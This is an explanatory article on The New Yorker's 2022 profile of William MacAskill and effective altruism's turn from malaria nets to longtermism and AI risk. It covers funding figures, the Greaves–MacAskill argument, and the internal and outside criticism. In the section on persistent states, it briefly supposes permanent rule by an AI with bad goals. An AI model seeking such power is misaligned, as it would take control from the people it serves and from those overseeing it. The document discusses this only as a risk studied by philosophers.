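# The New Yorker's 2022 profile of William MacAskill and effective altruism's turn to longtermism

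## From malaria nets to existential risk, 2007 to 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. It took shape in Britain and the United States in the late 2000s and first became known for urging people in rich countries to pay for things like malaria nets. In August 2022 The New Yorker published "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", Gideon Lewis-Kraus's profile of William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford and one of the movement's founders. By then many of the movement's leading figures worried most about the far future, and about artificial intelligence (AI) in particular. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which came out days later, defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

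The movement grew out of an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer concluded that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. This principle applies however far away the victims are, so people who could save a life abroad by giving up some luxuries seem to have the same duty.

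Singer's essay did not settle which charity to give to. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities achieve the most per dollar. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give career advice, naming it after the length of a working life. Some of its early followers chose "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The two Oxford groups then set up an umbrella organization and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

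Unlike ordinary charities, these groups practised cause prioritisation, comparing whole problems to decide where the next dollar or career should go. Once malaria is being compared with factory farming, human extinction is hard to leave out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already written in 2003, in a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, that people who want the greatest total welfare should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some insiders say the movement's leaders shared this concern from the start.

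### The argument for longtermism

The argument has three premises. Their fullest statement from this period is a paper by MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

The claim that future people count extends Singer's point about distance from space to time. Rejecting it would require valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, admit that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a life saved a thousand years from now would weigh about one twenty-thousandth of a life saved today. They report a near-consensus among moral philosophers for a rate of zero. Economists are less united, with 38% of specialists agreeing in a survey the paper cites.

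There could be very many future people. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Ten billion people per century for a million years makes 100 trillion people, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as a very cautious figure. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup>, ten billion times higher, because it includes small chances that humans settle other star systems or that conscious software exists in vast numbers. When such scenarios are averaged, the largest one given any credence mostly determines the result.

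Longtermism assumes that people today can affect the lives of people in the far future. Most of what anyone does today will have no predictable effect in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that would last extremely long once the world entered them. Extinction is the obvious one. Another is permanent rule by an AI with bad goals, or by a dictator who uses AI to defeat every rival and then hands power to it. An action that changes the odds of entering such a state has effects that do not fade over time. Greaves and Tarsney put this premise first in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, where they describe the standard argument as starting from the claim that nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology pose worryingly high risks, which society could reduce.

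Longtermism follows fairly easily from these premises, since it is only the view that the far future is *a* key priority. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill mean decisions about which career to choose and how to spend money that isn't committed to a particular cause. They take the far future to begin about a century from now. To make their case, they need an option that is much better than the best near-term one. Their benchmark is malaria nets, at roughly $4,000 per life saved. The table gives their estimates of the expected lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

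| Use of $100 | If 10<sup>14</sup> future people | If 10<sup>18</sup> | If 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

In the cautious column, the nets beat asteroid work easily and pandemic work narrowly. Only AI work beats the nets, by a factor of 4,000. The AI estimate also has the least support, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 5% median in the expert surveys they cite, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. They also apply the reasoning to a graduate named Adam, who can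 train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and find that it favours AI safety.

### Objections and replies

Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that no one can predict effects so remote, and they give a good example of the problem. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably have overlooked science and might have backed spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They reply that knowing one has missed things is no reason to stop weighing probabilities. One adds a category for everything one has not thought of and acts on the best estimate. They add that society could pay for research into the question or save the money until better options appear.

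That is a better answer to the charge of ignorance than to the charge of arbitrariness. If every number is a guess, someone with different guesses can reach the opposite conclusion. In one example from Greaves and MacAskill, there are 100 trillion future people, the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. AI work then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than the nets save. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but concede that the matter is contentious.

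Another worry concerns tiny probabilities multiplied by huge stakes. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most likely places for their argument to fail. They reply, first, that any consistent rule against such gambles must at some point refuse a vastly larger benefit because its probability is very slightly lower, which also seems wrong. Second, they argue that the odds need not be so tiny. They put the chance that $1 billion would avert an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 or better, and people wear helmets against one-in-a-million risks.

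The second reply works for governments and perhaps for billionaires. For someone giving $10,000, the authors' illustration gives a figure of one in ten billion, and they grant that the case is less clear for such donors. This is awkward for a movement that grew by persuading individual donors.

The third dispute is over the value of creating people. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would still be terrible for those it killed, but the people who never came to exist would have lost nothing. A related position holds that we must not create miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a bad outcome from AI need not leave the world empty. If a huge population will live under the wrong ruler, improving those lives matters on most views. This answer does not meet the objection for asteroids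 and pandemics, because nearly all the value in those rows of the table comes from lives that would otherwise never begin, so here too the argument relies on AI.

Some critics read the theory as permission to neglect people alive today. *against longtermism*, a 2020 blog post about an earlier draft of the paper, says it tells people to ignore anything that happens in the next 100 to 1,000 years. The more careful 2021 version compares malaria nets only with far-future options that do no overall harm in the near term, and it denies that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms.

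### An illustrative calculation

Suppose malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, so $10 million saves 2,000 people. Suppose also that spending the same $10 million another way would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If extinction would otherwise come within the lifetimes of the 8 billion people alive today, this would save 8,000 of them in expectation, four times as many as the nets. Counting 10 trillion future people as well raises the expected number to about 10 million.

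The result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which is an assumption. Counting only people now alive, the two options save the same number of lives if $10 million cuts the risk by one in 4 million. Counting 10 trillion future people, they do so at one in 5 billion. Scaled down to $10 million, the AI estimate that Greaves and MacAskill offer as a lower bound is one in 10 million. That would save 800 people now alive, fewer than the nets, or a million with future people included. The pessimistic combination they reject scales to one in a trillion, which would save ten lives even with all 10 trillion future people included. The two guesses differ by a factor of 100,000, enough to change which option saves more lives when future people are counted.

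### Where the money went

The movement's largest funder chose to prioritize AI risk before that paper existed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell and gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had long thought the problem important and neglected but doubted that early work could help, until conversations about open technical problems changed his mind. He called the decision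 a bet, mainly of senior staff time, and warned that it would be easy to do harm. A one-in-ten chance of such upheaval within 20 years matters to people now alive, so this case did not depend on counting trillions of future people.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI at or near the top of its list of problems since the same year. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy said it would probably put at least half of its capital into long-termist giving and about 10% into "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell lists Open Philanthropy's decision among its reasons for starting to seek other donors in earnest in late 2017. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Open Philanthropy reduced its gifts to GiveWell's charities after 2017. It still recommended about $70 million for GiveWell's top charities and newer projects in 2018.

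Poverty still received the most money. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives a very rough split of the $416 million that the movement spent in 2019: $185 million (44%) for global health, $55 million (13%) for farm animals, $41 million (10%) for preventing pandemics and other biological threats, and $40 million (10%) for AI.

Poverty funding then rose sharply. GiveWell raised $293 million in 2020, according to a GiveWell report that a reader quotes under *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. GiveWell raised $595 million in 2021, including $300 million from Open Philanthropy, and $603 million in 2022, including $350 million from Open Philanthropy. But the amount GiveWell passed on or spent fell by 17% in 2022, to $439 million, because it held back part of Open Philanthropy's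 gift, expecting smaller ones later.

Funding for poverty rose over the period, despite the dip in one donor's giving, but its share of the total is harder to determine. The Forum tally gives global health about 63% of $2.6 billion in grants since 2012. It leaves out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, such as those for criminal justice reform, so comparing that 63% with the 44% for 2019 doesn't reveal a trend. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022) charts Open Philanthropy's grants by year. Global health leads in most years, and catastrophic risks usually come second from 2017. Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant only in 2015, so poverty's share most likely shrank after that. 80,000 Hours also had the impression that money available for longtermist work was growing faster than money for global health. The movement's committed funds rose from about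 $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, helped by Sam Bankman-Fried's new cryptocurrency fortune.

### What members wanted

The shift is clearer in people's work and priorities than in the movement's spending. Among the most engaged respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, a regular poll of the movement, 80,000 Hours found that 18% of work went to AI and 6% to global poverty. Leaders who met in 2020 thought, on average, that AI should get 28% of the movement's combined money and labour, and global poverty 9%. The actual shares were roughly estimated at 13% and 30%. Many of those at the meeting worked for longtermist organisations, so their views are a poor guide to those of the wider membership, but they were also the people running the movement. 80,000 Hours advised anyone unsure between global health and a more neglected area to "default away from global health".

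Ordinary members moved more slowly. Global poverty was still the highest-rated cause in Moss's *EA Survey 2020*, although its rating had fallen over successive surveys while those of AI risk and animal welfare had risen. By late 2022 AI risk was rated about as highly as global poverty. Of about 3,000 respondents that year, 38% gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 21% only to a neartermist one, meaning work that mainly helps those alive now or soon. Another 26% gave their top rating to both kinds. The highly engaged favoured longtermist causes by 47% to 13%, while the less engaged slightly favoured neartermist ones. The highly engaged had also grown from 44% of respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which would have raised AI risk's average rating even if no individual had changed their mind. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed that effects on the very long-term future matter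 most in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism.

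## The argument inside the movement, December 2021 to summer 2022

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers in the movement, published a long criticism of how its thinkers study existential risk. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their field relied heavily on a few rich donors. Open Philanthropy alone had given Cremer's institute more than $14 million.

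### Who decides which risks matter

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the "techno-utopian approach", their term for a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, which can mean creating as many happy beings as possible. Combined with these views, strong longtermism makes protecting that future an overwhelming duty.

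Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. A nuclear war that kills everyone would qualify, and so would a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly but never advance much technologically. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would put those two outcomes in the same category. They accepted that an unpopular view can be true, but thought it risky to rely on a single unusual view when the stakes involve everyone.

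Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential risks more neutrally, as threats to humanity's long-term potential. Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential, or when we are safe from them, without first deciding what that potential is. They thought extinction was the easier case, since nearly everyone wants to avoid it.

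They also objected to judging each hazard by whether it could kill everyone, because that test favours AI, where nobody can yet rule out speculative scenarios, over climate change, where far more data exists. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also study how vulnerable societies are and how one failure sets off others. For instance, a moderate volcanic eruption could cause a catastrophe by knocking out critical infrastructure.

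The disagreement mattered most for policy. Cremer and Kemp asked why researchers so rarely consider stopping new technology if it causes most of the danger. Ord thought AI was the largest risk of the coming century, yet he recommended research into safe advanced AI over a moratorium. Bostrom had written about a world so vulnerable to new inventions that only constant surveillance could protect it, perhaps with "freedom tags" that film and record their wearers. Cremer and Kemp feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Their main precedent was the nuclear age, when the United States gave the president alone the ability to launch an attack.

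They wanted researchers to study extinction risk separately from the question of which future would be best, and to state their moral assumptions openly. They also wanted the field to be more diverse and to have assemblies of ordinary citizens approve its policy recommendations. They argued that citizens would never sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. That is probably true, but a longtermist would point out that future people can't take part in these assemblies.

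In a 2021 EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and the published version was the 28th. She and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding, and some had tried to prevent publication. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. She thought the fear was harmful either way, because a field is not free if people in it are afraid to criticise donors' views.

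MacAskill replied under the post that it pained him to hear this. He offered to fund critical work on EA, longtermism or the practical conclusions people drew from them, and asked anyone interested to email him. One grantmaker wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors in any funding decision. Another wrote that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

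These promises were public and specific, and Cremer had not accused any funder of retaliating. But she wanted donors to give up some control, a much larger request than money for critics. In *EA Structural Reforms*, a list she circulated among funders afterwards, she proposed protection for whistleblowers and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking. Each organisation would halve its reliance on the movement's own donors within five years. Over the same period, funding decisions would pass to groups of experts and randomly chosen members, starting with small experimental funds.

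Many of the objections under the post concerned the paper's quality. One commenter thought it tried to do too much at once and often cited a source where it needed an argument. The commenter was also astonished that Cremer and Kemp, after consulting so many reviewers, had made no case for "differential technological development", the strategy of building protective technologies before dangerous ones. Another member read the paper as an argument for "degrowth", deliberately shrinking the economy. Cremer and Kemp had written that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent, and a critic replied that nearly half of all children would die in such a future. Their defenders answered that people can oppose a particular technology without opposing progress, as they do in places that ban government use of facial recognition.

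The first commenter also thought that funders should eventually stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, though not over this paper. But the commenter admitted that funders who hold the dominant view will find it hard to tell a bad criticism from an unwelcome one, which was much of what worried Cremer.

### How to spend a fortune

In 2013 about a dozen people worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's. They started on £15,000 a year and ate baguettes and hummus for lunch every day. MacAskill had lent the organisation his entire savings, £7,000, so that it could pay them. By May 2022, when MacAskill (2022) recalled those days in *EA and the current funding situation*, Bankman-Fried had an estimated fortune of $24 billion from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and intended to give away essentially all of it.

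Even spending only the investment returns on the movement's committed wealth would mean giving about $2 billion a year. Bankman-Fried's new foundation, the FTX Future Fund, hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. MacAskill supposed it would give $300 million. That would be perhaps 30% of all the movement's giving that year, but $1.2 billion less than the returns on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and one FTX colleague. Few organisations working on AI or pandemics could use such sums.

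MacAskill described two ways to fail. Errors of commission included wasting money, funding harmful projects and tempting people to believe whatever would get them a grant. An error of omission would be thinking too small and leaving good undone. He thought omission was the more likely mistake, partly because people criticise failed projects but seldom notice those that nobody started. He concluded that the right attitude was "judicious ambition".

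His calculations supported the ambition. A weekend retreat that costs $200 per student pays for itself if it has better than a one in 500,000 chance of turning a student into someone who later gives away $100 million. If a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each and 99 achieve nothing, but the last reveals a way to spend $100 million that is 20% better than the alternative, the funder has gained the equivalent of $20 million for $10 million. MacAskill estimated that outreach had so far raised $150 for every dollar spent. Much of this was FTX money, but he thought the ratio would be far above 10 to 1 even for someone who doubted that such a success could be repeated.

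Other members were more worried about what the money was doing to the movement. Nathan Young had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, and in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) he called it surreal that he could apply for jobs paying five times as much. In April, about four weeks before MacAskill's post, Rosenfeld reported in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) that people now asked him about spending more often than they raised the standard objections to EA. They wanted to know why a charity-minded movement paid for his transatlantic flights or sent privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend. Rosenfeld thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, but some committed members disliked it too. People were also confused to hear that the movement had more money than it could spend well while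 malaria was still killing people.

Rosenfeld also worried that the money would affect people's judgement. A new student who started a longtermist group could get pay, flights to conferences and free dinners, which gave them little reason to examine longtermism closely. He had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but worked on it because of the funding. Longtermist work was the best-funded part of the movement, and also the part where mistakes would be hardest to discover.

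Some replied that frugality had put them off. One had taken the early reluctance to spend as a sign that members did not mean what they said. Todd thought that frugality had been useful proof of sincerity, because it is hard to fake, and that the movement now needed some other proof.

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking (2022) described what the money was paying for in universities. Some organisers read newcomers a prepared script, and some recorded details of private conversations in a database without asking. One admitted that if a series of moves could turn an undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

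Hawking thought this drove away the people the movement most needed. He imagined two students at an introductory session. Alice disputes an assumption, the organisers thank her and carry on without answering, and she leaves unimpressed. Bob arrives feeling aimless, finds the case very persuasive and wants it to be true. An organiser whose job is to produce "highly engaged" members will spend more time on Bob, and after enough years the movement will consist mostly of people like him. Yet the movement's leaders had said that skill at setting priorities was among the things they lacked most, ahead of technical expertise in AI.

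One commenter pointed out that Alice and Bob are invented, and Hawking's other evidence came mostly from friends. A Cambridge organiser added that people at a nearby table at a freshers' fair had overheard about ten groups of students calling EA a cult, a small share of the thousands of students who had passed. *University EA groups need fixing*, a 2023 post, describes a first-hand experience closer to Bob's. Its writer went home from a retreat a convinced longtermist who prioritised AI safety, and after several months felt "duped".

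MacAskill's retreat calculation doesn't include these drawbacks. It compares only money spent with money raised. He did warn that lavish spending could send the wrong message and that a reputation for extravagance could threaten the whole movement. But students who leave rarely explain why, so organisers can count their recruits far more easily than the people they lose.

A commenter under MacAskill's post thought he had overlooked the worst danger, that so much money would attract people willing to deceive others to get it. MacAskill had mentioned that the movement's funds could shrink a lot if FTX crashed, which it did six months later.

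### Whether to mention the far future

The spending dispute also led Todd to suggest that the movement stop attracting people by telling them they could save a life for a few thousand dollars. The movement had long used this pitch, but it was an odd introduction to a group whose leaders now wanted to persuade top computer scientists to work on AI. Members disagreed about what should replace it.

Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, wanted to leave moral philosophy out of pitches for effective altruism. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Nanda (2022) argued that two claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He put his own estimate for AI at probably 10–20%. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared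 more about people alive now than about distant generations and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but none of this affected his choice of work.

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, agreed in April. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022), he cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Readers under about 50 might therefore die from it, along with everyone they knew. He saw no point in first asking them to care about the year 30,000. Longtermists might in theory spend more on slow gains, such as slightly faster economic growth over centuries, but he rarely saw them do so.

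Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives today, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. He was confident that $30 million could reduce the risk by more than one in a million. But the comparison depends on the estimates used. On the lower-bound estimate from Greaves and MacAskill, AI work saves fewer lives for the same money than malaria nets do, unless future people are counted. With Nanda's 1% risk instead of their 0.1%, and the same proportional reduction, $30 million would save about 20,000 people now alive. Nanda's argument therefore works without longtermism only for people who accept something like his estimate of the risk and believe that money can reduce it.

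Commenters raised the second of those conditions with Nanda. An important problem is not worth a career unless someone has a decent plan for it, and some people in the field thought that careless work on AI or biology would make matters worse. Someone already working on factory farming could reply that their problem was important and neglected too. Others objected that he was using "EA" to mean work on AI and pandemics, which left out everyone with different priorities. Nanda had anticipated a related worry, that if the early movement had simply told people to fight global poverty, without explaining how it compared causes, it might never have taken up existential risk.

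MacAskill replied to Alexander after the profile had appeared. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he preferred longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He meant the weaker version, which he thought led to the same actions as strong longtermism in most cases. He argued that people who learn only the means to a goal may go wrong when circumstances change. Someone who gives up beef for their health may simply eat more chicken, which doesn't help animals. Someone who cares only about surviving AI might decide that the benefits to people now alive justify rushing its development. They might also lose interest if progress slowed, or overlook the danger that humans would control AI and use it to make bad values permanent.

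He also doubted that existential risk was easier to promote than longtermism. In message tests with the educated public, the two ideas did about equally well, while AI ranked last among roughly ten risks that people wanted governments to prepare for. One commenter was not persuaded, arguing that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only gives them something else to doubt.

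Some members rejected longtermism. In *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, Melchin (2021) wrote that she wanted to make the future good but had little interest in making it long or populous. She did not think the world was great now and was not convinced that it would become great, which removes much of the reason to want more of it. She also doubted that anyone could identify a permanent bad state that people today could prevent or improve. Without one, she thought it better to improve the world in traditional ways. Greaves and MacAskill believe that AI could bring about such a state, so Melchin disagreed with them about the facts as well as about what is valuable.

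## The profile of August 2022 and the responses to it

The New Yorker published *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* online on 8 August 2022 and printed it in the 15 August issue as *Do Better*. According to the online subtitle, the movement had set out to help the global poor, and now MacAskill's followers "fret about runaway A.I." The subtitle left open whether they had seen the threats clearly or lost their way. Some critics later disputed this account of the movement's history, arguing that its leaders had cared about AI all along.

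### Money, messaging and candour

According to Lewis-Kraus (2022), reading Singer as a Cambridge undergraduate led MacAskill to a strict moralism. His early arguments with Ord were about poverty. Ord favoured the Fred Hollows Foundation, whose treatments for blindness in poor countries can cost only $25 each, and MacAskill called winning him over to deworming charities "my first big win". By 2022 MacAskill was uneasy about how far the movement had come from its frugal student days. The Philosopher's account of the interview describes him as anxious that the movement had taken on the business culture of a well-funded multinational.

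Much of the money was going back into the movement. Lewis-Kraus accepted that this could make sense, since a few thousand dollars is little to spend on recruiting the next Bankman-Fried. But he thought it somewhat resembled multilevel marketing, in which recruits earn money by finding more recruits. Placing a high enough value on members' time can also justify laundry services for undergraduates or, as one person told him with a wince, retreats that teach people how to run retreats. Josh Morrison, a kidney donor who had founded a pandemic-response organisation, had complained on the EA Forum about the "Ponzi-ishness of the whole thing". Other members had been raising similar worries since the spring.

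Cremer, who co-wrote "Democratising Risk", told The New Yorker that funders were shaping the movement's priorities. She complained that everyone now had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried, as if being good at crypto made him good at public policy. She had also met MacAskill to discuss her experience as a critic, and felt he had listened perfunctorily and done nothing.

Other dissenters told Lewis-Kraus that the leaders would say anything in public if it maximised their impact. He thought some of this was paranoid, such as the rumours of secret documents and clandestine councils, but he found a core group that controlled public messaging. Its members had debated how to explain that climate change was probably less important than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". He even wondered whether MacAskill had calculated the effect of taking him for a swim in a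 freezing lake, a suspicion that nobody could dispel because any further sign of spontaneity might also be calculated.

### What members thought of it

Most comments on the EA Forum were warm. One reader called the article neither hagiographic nor a hit piece, and a highly engaged member said they had learned a lot from it. Another worried that its emphasis on personal sacrifice would put people off. First impressions mattered because few people had heard of effective altruism. One university organiser who polled students outside a dining hall found that fewer than about 10% had.

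In another discussion, a member thought the profile was the most flawed of three recent articles about the movement, though also the most ambitious. He noted that it left out the shortage of skilled people in the fields the movement cared about, which was arguably the main reason for spending so much on recruitment. He also thought Cremer's remark about podcasts was unfair, because three hours was a normal length for that show, which was mainly about careers, and Bankman-Fried was by far the most successful example of earning to give. But he added that it was worth learning the priorities of such a big new funder, which rather supports Cremer's claim that people were listening to Bankman-Fried because he had the money.

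The most detailed review came from a member who posts as "technicalities". He thought the movement was now powerful enough to deserve public scrutiny and that Lewis-Kraus had got the essence right. He credited Lewis-Kraus with not caricaturing utilitarianism, which would have been easy. Lewis-Kraus had also considered whether MacAskill was acting in bad faith and, as the reviewer read him, rejected the idea. The reviewer was surprised to find so little about AI risk, which is also easy to mock.

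His main complaints were about gossip and false balance. He objected that the article named girlfriends and buildings for no good reason and revealed a dissident's gender. He found the suspicion about the lake funny because Lewis-Kraus had shown no such suspicion in an earlier profile of a businessman who presumably chose his words just as carefully.

The reviewer also found mistakes in the profile. Lewis-Kraus had reported an argument from *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of MacAskill's first book. Srinivasan had written that effective altruists had no principled reason to share the outlook of the "benevolent capitalist" and could also earn money for radical causes, as Engels did when he worked in a mill to support Marx. The reviewer pointed out that Engels was himself a benevolent capitalist, since he ran the mill and inherited a fifth of it. Lewis-Kraus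 had also put the chance of human extinction in the next century at "about 1–6, or the odds of Russian roulette". As the reviewer hinted, a one-in-six chance means odds of one to five. More seriously, Ord's one-in-six estimate, presumably the source, covers all existential catastrophes and not only extinction.

### The "convenient" conclusion

Lewis-Kraus found it "convenient" that a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that people in their own fields were the most likely to safeguard humanity's future. The exasperated reviewer replied that people call you a crank and a trespasser if you worry that experts in another field are ignoring something, but accuse you of delusions of grandeur if you worry about the worst your own field could do.

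He was right that a warning has to come from somebody, so that person's profession alone can't discredit it. But his reply leaves out what the person wants done. A virologist who wants dangerous laboratories closed is arguing against their own interest, unlike one who wants more money for virology. In 2022 the movement was mostly making the second kind of request. It wanted more research on AI safety and more people recruited to do it, and Ord had recommended such research over a moratorium. The reply also works better for the computer scientists than for the philosophers, because the philosophers were not warning about dangers from their own field.

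The movement's history, though, counts against the charge. The same philosophers spent their first years recommending malaria nets, deworming pills and careers in banking, none of which required philosophers. The first people to promote worry about AI were not protecting an established profession either. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes a member who admitted that none of the main advocates for any cause had a background in it. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had dropped out of high school.

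Srinivasan had made a similar charge about donors seven years earlier. She noted that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn were funding work on existential risk. She was not surprised that the movement was popular in Silicon Valley. "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" she asked.

None of this shows that the argument about AI is wrong, but self-interest is a reason to check it more carefully, especially where it depends on guesses. Its weak point is the estimate of how much good AI work does per dollar, which Greaves and MacAskill admitted rests on no hard evidence.

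### Outside readers and the selling of the book

Readers outside the movement were more divided. *Effective Altruism* (2022), a blog post from 10 August, calls the article a "lovely profile". Another blogger wrote the same day, in *Eccentric Effective Altruists* (2022), that MacAskill came across as self-programmed and doctrinaire even when trying to be spontaneous.

The harshest comments were about AI. In a discussion of *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* on the website Tildes, one reader mourned people who had once given much of their modest salaries to deworming, and thought a "secular doomsday cult for rich people" had subverted their movement. This reader hadn't been fully aware of any shift until reading the article. Another thought that dangerous AI was 100 to 10,000 years away, if it ever came, while climate change could bring war within a century. A third asked how anyone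 could know that AI was a 100-year problem and not a 10-year one, and pointed out that all of GiveWell's top charities still helped poor people in Africa and that GiveWell was directing more than $500 million a year.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest critics, saw the burst of articles around MacAskill's book as a sales campaign. In Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022), Torres described it as the second phase of a plan to win over billionaires and governments first, and then the public.

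Torres's best evidence is MacAskill's 2019 post about whether to define longtermism in a weaker or a stronger way. MacAskill thought the stronger view was "probably right" but came to prefer the weaker definition, partly because it appealed to more of the public, including policymakers and business leaders. He expected to achieve most of what he wanted if they accepted that much. So he chose the definition in his book partly to persuade more people, though he explained the choice publicly.

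The book also leaves out the vast future populations of digital people that Greaves and MacAskill had counted in their academic paper. When a Reddit user asked whether it covered digital minds, MacAskill said that he had really wanted to include the topic but had run out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill was afraid of sounding "too crazy-weird". That may be right, but Torres offered no direct evidence, and MacAskill had linked to a paper on digital minds in his reply.

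Torres went further and called the whole movement a grift that aimed to maximise "the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists". The phrase comes from a Forum post about whether to spend money now or invest it. Its writer thought it plausible that winning people over mattered about as much as controlling wealth. One member's speculation about investment is poor evidence of the movement's aim.

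### Whether the movement changed direction

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that AI and existential risk had been the priority of the movement's leaders from the start. She thought several writers, including Lewis-Kraus, had been wrong to describe a "mission drift" from malaria nets to AI, encouraged by Silicon Valley billionaires. In her view, fighting poverty was the movement's public face, which gave it credibility and brought in recruits, and the only recent change was that the leaders had become more open about what they wanted.

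She had spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part. From more than 12,000 texts she selected 4,836 for analysis, including 1,197 from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum that closed in 2014. She read them closely, used web archives to recover deleted pages, and followed grants from funders to organisations. She did not interview members, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coached them on talking to outsiders and she expected them to be more candid among themselves.

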